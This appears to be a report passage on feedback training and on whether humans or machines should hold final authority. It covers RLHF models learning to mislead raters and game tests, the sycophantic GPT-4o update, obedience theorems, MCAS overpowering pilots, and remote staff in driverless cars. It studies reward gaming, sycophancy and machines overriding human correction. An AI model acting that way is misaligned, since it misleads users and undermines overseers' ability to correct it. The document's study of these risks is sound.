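Ratings cause a different problem when people can't tell whether an answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using models that are now old and small. In the study, 35 people judged answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes for each answer, and ten programming students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers already knew which answers were right.

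The researchers trained the models on automatic scores that imitated human judgment. For reading questions, they used one scorer based on people's general preferences between chatbots and another based on ratings of similar answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases.

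| Task and training signal | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward signal caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

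The study doesn't show how much today's models mislead raters. Its evaluators had little time and could only judge answers right or wrong. But the problem it describes doesn't depend on a model's size. If raters accept a wrong answer and a right one equally often, training on their ratings doesn't favor the right one.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, trying to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

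OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 15%, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.65. If two such changes together raise the weight to 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. A developer who tested each change separately would miss the problem.

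The final tests also failed to detect the sycophancy. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial couldn't settle the experts' doubts because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had probably contributed to the problem.

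Reducing flattery is also easier than making a model correct people. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, from 2026, tested inoculation on arithmetic problems in which users proposed wrong answers. Placing the inoculation instruction after the user's message reduced agreement with the wrong answer by an average of 20.9 percentage points. But in every condition, the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses. They refused, avoided a clear answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake. A developer who measured only agreement would count an evasive model as a success. Wichers and colleagues had reported better results on similar problems, but the newer test was designed to prevent shortcuts.

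### How far the comparison with skids goes

When a car's front wheels skid, steering further turns the wheels toward where the driver wants to go, but not the car. Similarly, training a language model on flawed ratings can produce answers that people like more but have less reason to trust. In both cases, the feedback a person gets most directly improves while the real aim suffers.

But the physics of tyres doesn't change. Engineers can find the point where the front tyres lose grip and teach drivers what to do beyond it. Nobody has found such a boundary for language models. Permission to cheat helped with Llama but had no clear benefit in the UK replication, and its effect can depend on a single word. So developers can't assume that permission is the right response to every fault.

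Training a model on one correction may also change how it responds to the next, whereas a car steers the same way after a skid. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests for each new model and each major change in training. They can train copies with instructions that prohibit the fault, permit it or don't mention it, then compare the copies on unrelated tasks. Each version needs several runs, because results can vary considerably even with the same prompt.

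### When a proof can replace a rating

A computer program can check the answers to some tasks, so people don't have to judge whether they look right. In a formal proof, every step must follow from axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and a program such as Lean can check each one. In 2026, AI models solved long-standing mathematical problems with proofs that such programs had checked. A program rejects an invalid step however convincing the explanation is, so the problem that Wen and colleagues found in ratings doesn't arise.

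A proof can also cover cases that tests miss. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a proof can cover all of them.

People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they mean. Suppose they ask for a program that sorts a list and require only that its output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof that it does will be valid. They also need to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Familiar symbols can mislead too. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative.

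Checking the statement is usually much easier than checking a long proof, because the statement may be only a few lines. Developers must also keep the model from changing the checker or adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. Otherwise the model could learn to pass the check without proving anything, just as coding models learned to pass tests without solving the problem.

### When there is no outside check

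Nobody can formally prove that advice is wise or that an essay is fair, but developers can give experts much more time than ordinary raters get to examine a small sample of such work. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions.

Developers can also mix in tasks whose answers they know and track how often raters accept wrong answers. The sample doesn't need to be large. If acceptance rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in one of the reading tests, 50 wrong answers before training and 50 after would show a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. If approval rises but correctness doesn't, developers should stop using those ratings as a reward until they understand why. The known tasks should be as hard as the real ones, because raters who catch simple mistakes may still miss subtle ones.

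Software that looks for deception is no easy substitute. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that was almost perfect at finding flaws researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but it did little better than chance on the misleading answers that arose from ordinary training.

Developers should also let experts' doubts delay a release even when the measurements look good, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update. Some faults will still get through, so developers need a way to undo a correction. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

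## Deciding whether the human or the machine has final authority

Developers can usually undo a bad change to a language model within a day, but a car that follows a bad order may crash within seconds. The car's designers therefore have to decide in advance whether the person or the software has final authority when the two disagree.

### Five ways to respond to an order

Suppose a driver steers further into a bend while the front tyres are sliding, and the car's software calculates that less steering would turn the car more. The car could turn the wheels as far as the driver steers, or only to the angle at which the tyres grip best. It could infer the path the driver wants and try to follow it, as stability control does. It could warn the driver and wait for confirmation. Or it could override the driver and set its own course.

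When a car is about to leave the road, asking the driver is useless because the car will be off the road before the driver answers. When a household robot is about to throw away a box of papers, asking takes a few seconds and may prevent an irreversible mistake. Limits on human commands suit dangers that engineers can measure beforehand, such as an aircraft stall. Having the machine do what it infers the person wants makes sense if the person's goal is obvious and only their action is wrong.

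### What the obedience theorems prove

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and may either follow it or do something else. The person and the robot benefit from the same outcomes, but only the person knows which outcomes those are. The person sometimes gives poor orders, but the worse an order is for them, the less likely they are to give it.

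According to the main theorem, a robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys if it uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then chooses the best action on average across the remaining possibilities. The best robot is completely obedient only if the person never makes a mistake. As the estimating robot learns more, it approaches the best possible performance and eventually follows only the orders that are right.

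Suppose a person is always better off on the coast road but orders the motorway by mistake one time in five. A car that obeys every order takes the coast road 80% of the time. A car that permanently adopts the road chosen in most of the first nine orders has a 98% chance of settling on the coast road.

The same arithmetic works against the person if their mistakes mostly go one way. If they give the wrong order four times in five, as someone with reversed controls might, the obedient car is wrong 80% of the time, while the other car has a 98% chance of settling on the wrong road. The theorem therefore does not protect against a consistent false belief unless the robot's model of the person allows for one. It also assumes that each step is independent of the last, so it does not cover skids or inverse responses.

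A robot can also be wrong about what people care about. Suppose a car considers only time and fuel, but its passenger gets sick on winding roads. The car treats orders to take the longer, straighter road as mistakes and learns to ignore them. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots that left out something people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered everything relevant, along with some things that weren't, obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who isn't sure whether something matters to people should therefore include it.

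A robot will never follow some orders if its model of human preferences is too simple. For example, if the model assumes that people either like or dislike speed, the best choice among 60, 80 and 100 km/h is always 60 or 100. The robot will never choose 80, even if someone who finds that speed comfortable keeps ordering it.

The way a robot estimates people's wishes also affects how obedient it is. The best robot in theory starts with assumptions about what people are likely to want. A simpler one looks only for the wishes that would make the orders so far most likely. This simpler robot follows a person's first order if any possible wish would make that order the best choice, and it does so whenever any other robot that estimates people's wishes would. Misjudging how often people make random mistakes doesn't change its actions, but it can change those of the theoretically best robot.

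Designers can use this to test for missing features. The simpler robot obeys ten orders, and the designers calculate how many it would have obeyed if each had been the first it received. If it would have refused more than a few, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this check helped robots that were missing features and did not harm the others.

In 2017, Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should err toward obedience for the time being but eventually decide which orders to follow. Robots have since become much more capable, but the advice depends on how complete their models of people are, and a robot can get better at driving without modeling people more completely.

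### What each mistake costs

Let p be the chance that the person is right when they and the machine disagree. Ignoring a right correction costs A, and obeying a wrong one costs B. On average, ignoring the person costs p·A and obeying them costs (1 − p)·B, so the machine should obey if

p > B/(A + B)

If ignoring a right correction is ten times as harmful as obeying a wrong one, the machine should obey a person who is right in more than one in eleven disagreements, or about 9%.

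This p can be much lower than the person's overall accuracy because it excludes the cases where both are right. Suppose the person is right 99% of the time and the machine 99.9%, their mistakes are independent, and there are only two options. When they disagree, the person is right only about 9% of the time. So even a machine that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the person is only just reliable enough that it could start to overrule them.

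Whether the human or the machine should have final authority depends on the operating conditions, as the invented replays of 200 interventions earlier in this report illustrate. Human interventions helped in 97% of cases at low speed, but in only 15 of 40 at high speed.

| Regime | Person right | Cost of ignoring a right correction | Cost of obeying a wrong one | Threshold | Obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
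| Low speed | 97% | 10 | 1 | 9% | Yes |
| High speed | 37.5% | 10 | 1 | 9% | Yes |
| High speed | 37.5% | 1 | 1 | 50% | No |
| High speed | 37.5% | 1 | 4 | 80% | No |

At high speed, the person was wrong in 25 of 40 interventions, but the machine should still obey if ignoring a correct intervention does ten times as much harm as obeying a wrong one. Obeying all 40 would then produce a total loss of 25, compared with 150 for ignoring them. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, ignoring the person is better, with a loss of 15 compared with 25 for obeying. This second result is uncertain, because with so few interventions the person's true success rate could be just above the 50% threshold at which obeying becomes better.

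Asking the human can be better than either obeying or overriding them. Suppose asking always produces the right answer, but the delay carries a loss of 0.2. At low speed, obeying carries an average loss of only 0.03, so asking isn't worthwhile. At high speed, with losses in a ratio of ten to one, obeying carries an average loss of 0.63, so asking would be worthwhile if there were time for an answer.

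### Orders to stop

A person needs to know less to stop a machine than to steer it, because they only have to notice that something is wrong, not which way to correct it. An unnecessary stop usually causes a short delay, while ignoring a necessary one could kill someone. If ignoring a necessary stop order does 1,000 times as much harm as obeying an unnecessary one, the machine should obey even a person who is right in only one disagreement out of 1,000.

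People outside the vehicle, such as police officers, need this authority too, because they may know of a danger that the car's sensors can't yet detect. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars after some entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

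But an order to stop can itself be dangerous. A car told to pull over has to keep moving while it steers to the roadside. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7 mph (11 km/h), according to The Robot Report. Stopping immediately would have been much safer.

In other cases, staying still is dangerous. In November 2026, a Waymo was stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego with the crossing gates down, and reversed through a gate to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. A rule against hitting barriers would have kept it on the tracks.

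Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) needs about 40 metres to stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and about 160 metres on a slippery road with a coefficient of 0.2. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a car that can detect how slippery a stretch of road is only when it gets there. Braking works at normal grip, but it can lead to a collision if an obstacle lies on or beyond the slippery stretch. The car then needs another tested escape, such as steering round the obstacle. Chernobyl's operators had a worse problem, because shutting down the reactor could at first raise its power.

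If cars are designed to check with remote staff when a situation is unclear, many may also stop at once because staff can't keep up with the requests. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and the requests had piled up. If cars send 100 requests a minute and staff can answer 80, 600 requests will be waiting after half an hour, and a new one will take seven and a half minutes to reach the front of the queue.

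In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the safe state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. In his view, the usual driverless classification arguably shouldn't apply to a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't. For designers, this means testing a separate way of stopping for each kind of place, so that a car on a railway crossing, for example, clears the tracks before it stops.

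### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Envelope protection is software that carries out the pilot's commands up to a set limit. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have hard limits. In normal operation, the pilot can't bank beyond 67°, pull more than about 2.5 g or exceed a maximum angle of attack, however far they move the stick. Boeing has traditionally used soft limits. On the 777, the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches the limit, but the pilot can exceed it by applying more force.

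With hard limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back without judging how close the wing is to stalling. US investigators found that this protection helped the captain of an Airbus A320 that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 by letting him pull fully back without risking a stall. But the software also softened the aircraft's response to the stick just before touchdown.

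Defenders of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet (9 km) over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, which damaged the aircraft but saved everyone on board. A limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, although a limit on the bank angle might have kept the aircraft from diving at all.

Hard limits also depend on accurate sensors. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar readings, so the software rejected the third. It then lowered the nose during normal flight, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) before the pilots stopped the descent. They had to keep pulling back until they switched off part of the air-data system, which disabled the protection. On Air France 447, by contrast, stall protection was unavailable when the pilot needed it.

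Accident statistics can't show which kind of limit is better. Airbus's figures show far fewer loss-of-control accidents per flight among the newest generation of airliners than among the one before. But that generation includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, and also benefits from better displays and training.

Fatal accidents are also too rare to reveal a moderate difference in safety between hard and soft limits. Suppose hard limits cut the rate of fatal accidents from 0.1 to 0.05 per million flights. After 50 million flights with each kind of limit, one would expect 5 accidents with soft limits and 2.5 with hard ones, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. Accident data leave out the flights on which a limit prevented an accident. Airlines' routine flight recordings would be more useful, because they show how often pilots reached a limit and what happened next.

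### Safety filters for drivers

A newer kind of protection, the safety filter, changes a driver's commands only as much as it must to keep the car safe. The filter calculates a safety margin h, which is zero at the point where even the best driving could only just keep the car out of trouble. It then chooses the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

h(next) ≥ (1 − α)·h

where α is the largest share of the margin that the driver may use up in one step. If α is 0.2, a margin of 10 can shrink to 8 and then to 6.4, but it never reaches zero. Far from danger, the driver can do almost anything. Closer in, the filter tightens gradually.

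*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) tested a gradual safety filter with 83 people in a racing simulator. Some drove with the gradual filter, some with a filter that took over completely at the last moment, and the rest without help. Drivers with the gradual filter left the track less often than those without help and felt about as much in control. The gradual filter stepped in for 30% of the driving time, compared with 20% for the last-moment filter, but its changes were on average 40% smaller. Drivers found the gradual filter smoother than the last-moment one and felt more in control with it, although the two didn't differ significantly in safety. People may therefore find frequent small changes easier to accept than less frequent, larger ones. However, the simulator didn't move, and nobody was in danger.

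A team at the Toyota Research Institute, which also helped fund the simulator study, has tested a filter in a real car. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026), a driver raced round a small oval whose bends had a 12-metre radius. The car reached 13.5 metres per second on the straights. Taking the bends at that speed would require about 1.5 g of lateral acceleration, more than ordinary tyres can supply. The filter slowed the car to 9.7 metres per second before the bends, which reduced the required acceleration to 0.8 g, and added steering where the driver steered too little.

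The car stayed on the track with the filter on, while a simulation of the driver's own commands ran off it in one bend. That simulation is weaker evidence than a run with the filter switched off, because it used the same model of the car as the filter and the driver might have steered differently without help. The filter also had to learn its safety margin from examples. In simulated tests, even well-trained versions failed about 8% of the time, and failures became more common when the filter had to predict further ahead. Versions trained on less informative examples classified some unsafe situations as safe.

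*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) deals with another weakness, in which the assistance can shift the boundary that is supposed to contain it. The remedy is to define the safe region by a baseline that doesn't depend on the assistance. Two crashes had already shown a similar weakness in software that limits each action but not their total.

### When the software overpowered the pilots

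The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that lowered the nose when it detected a high angle of attack, relying on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots correctly tried to raise it, and the captain countered the system more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

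Each time MCAS acted, it could move the horizontal tail up to 2.5° toward nose-down. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS could act again. If a pilot undid only 2° of each 2.5° movement, five rounds would leave the tail 2.5° further nose-down than when it started. Eventually, pulling on the column could no longer hold the nose up.

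On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the automatic system from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled that safeguard for MCAS because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. The pilot's natural correction therefore no longer stopped the nose-down trim.

The pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the electric trim. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft did this and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but they were flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A switch that gives people final authority is therefore useful only if they can identify the fault in time and control the machine afterwards.

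| Case | What the person did | What the software did | Who was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Pulled the nose up | Had lost its stall protection | Neither |
| Lion Air 610 | Tried to raise the nose | Pushed it down | The person |
| Lufthansa A321 | Pulled back | Lowered the nose | The person |
| Dallas and colleagues' test car | Steered too little | Slowed down and steered more | The software |

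The pilots of Air France 447 and Lion Air 610 both pulled back on the controls, which was a mistake on the Air France flight but correct on the Lion Air flight. Software can't distinguish the two cases from the control movements alone. It also needs an accurate angle of attack reading, and the sensor on the Lion Air flight gave a false one.

### When people overrule AI advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covered 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved the result when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. This suggests that people often couldn't tell when to accept the AI's advice.

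Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved enormously since. The AI would now do better than the person on many more of the tasks, and there the same pattern would count against giving people the final say. But the average also hides large differences between people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Final authority could therefore depend on a person's record as well as on the regime.

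In a newer experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people check facts with help from an AI. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. In this experiment, the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the uncertain cases, along with the AI's prediction. That works only if the AI's confidence is justified, which is not true of a robot that has misread reversed controls, because it is most confident when it is wrong.

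### Mistakes by remote staff

Driverless cars offer a direct test of whether the human or the machine should have final authority, because they can send remote staff requests for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on answers from seven companies, all of which said their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its software follows a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so, and that a truck that gets no reply would pull off the road or make another safe manoeuvre (Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

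An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on that assurance. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then asked remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. A staff member in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, but nobody was hurt.

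The senator's office asks whether a slow connection might have given the remote worker outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, since the bus was standing still and Waymo reports an average delay of 0.15 seconds for its US staff. A more likely weakness is that one wrong answer was enough to move the car out of a safe position. If wrongly driving on is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only if the answer is more than 99.9% likely to be right. The car could have requested a second person's answer or waited until the stop arms folded.

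Remote driving gives people more direct authority. Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), and Electrek (2026) reports three crashes that happened while they were doing so. In July 2025, a remote driver took a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. The third crash was in Houston. The first two cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay, before the remote driver sees what has happened, though none of these reports shows that delay caused a crash.

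Waymo says its remote staff don't drive. Some could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but the company told the senator that this had happened only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). None of the seven companies would disclose how often remote staff step in. The incidents show that remote staff can make a car less safe, but without those figures nobody outside the companies can calculate how often they do, or how often they prevent something worse.

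### How a machine should refuse

If a machine may refuse an order, people need to know why it refused and whether they can insist. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose that the machine first check whether the order is possible, then whether it is safe, whether it breaks a law or moral rule, and whether something else is more urgent. It must give a reason whenever it refuses.

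Under this proposal, a user can overrule a machine's refusal if it protects only the user or rests on legal or moral grounds, but not if it protects other people. If the machine refuses because it would be damaged or has a more important task, the user can insist only in an emergency. To insist, a person must show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. For example, a passenger could force a taxi to make an illegal U-turn on an empty street to reach a hospital, but not to drive at a pedestrian.

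The proposal is an untested sketch, and its hardest cases remain unresolved. One example is a robot guide dog that won't cross because a car is running a red light. Slavkovik and colleagues first say that the owner shouldn't be able to force it to cross, but later argue that people may accept risks to themselves. Explaining the refusal helps only if the owner has time to listen.

They also suggest that a driverless car could stop letting people take over at night if too many accidents had happened during night-time takeovers. Setting authority by driving conditions requires a fair comparison, because people may take over on the darkest and wettest nights, when the automation would also have had more accidents. A manufacturer should replay those takeovers with the automation in control before it concludes that the drivers were the problem.

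### The case for keeping human authority

The strongest argument for leaving people in charge, even though they make all the mistakes described so far, is that a machine can't verify its own judgement. MCAS had no second reading to check its faulty sensor against. A robot whose model omits carsickness counts each of the passenger's objections as more evidence of human error. In both cases, the person's resistance is the best available sign that something is wrong with the machine, but the machine works against it.

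An exception that lets software block human corrections it judges to be mistaken can also go wrong much more often than it helps. Suppose people push the wrong way in one correction out of 1,000. The software detects 95% of these mistakes, but also flags 1% of good corrections. Out of 100,000 corrections, it will block 95 bad ones and 999 good ones. If blocking a good correction does ten times as much harm as allowing a bad one, the software does about 100 times as much harm as it prevents.

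The result depends on how often people make mistakes. Of the 40 high-speed interventions, 25 did harm, and the same software would block about 24 of those and probably none of the others. An exception is therefore easiest to defend in conditions where people are often wrong, provided a separate measurement confirms that the machine is in those conditions. If the software could block any intervention it classified as a mistake, in all conditions, it would mostly block correct ones.

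Human authority also limits how far a mistake can spread. A flaw in an override rule affects every vehicle that runs the software, whereas drivers usually make their mistakes one at a time. The exception is a mistake that comes from a common misconception, such as the belief that a driver should steer further in a front-wheel skid. Manufacturers also have an interest in how they define human error, because the definition can shift blame from the product to its user. For both reasons, someone other than the manufacturer should check the figures behind any rule that lets a machine overrule people.

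None of this requires removing stability control or envelope protection. Boeing kept MCAS when it repaired the 737 MAX, but greatly limited the system's authority. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer move the tail further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column.
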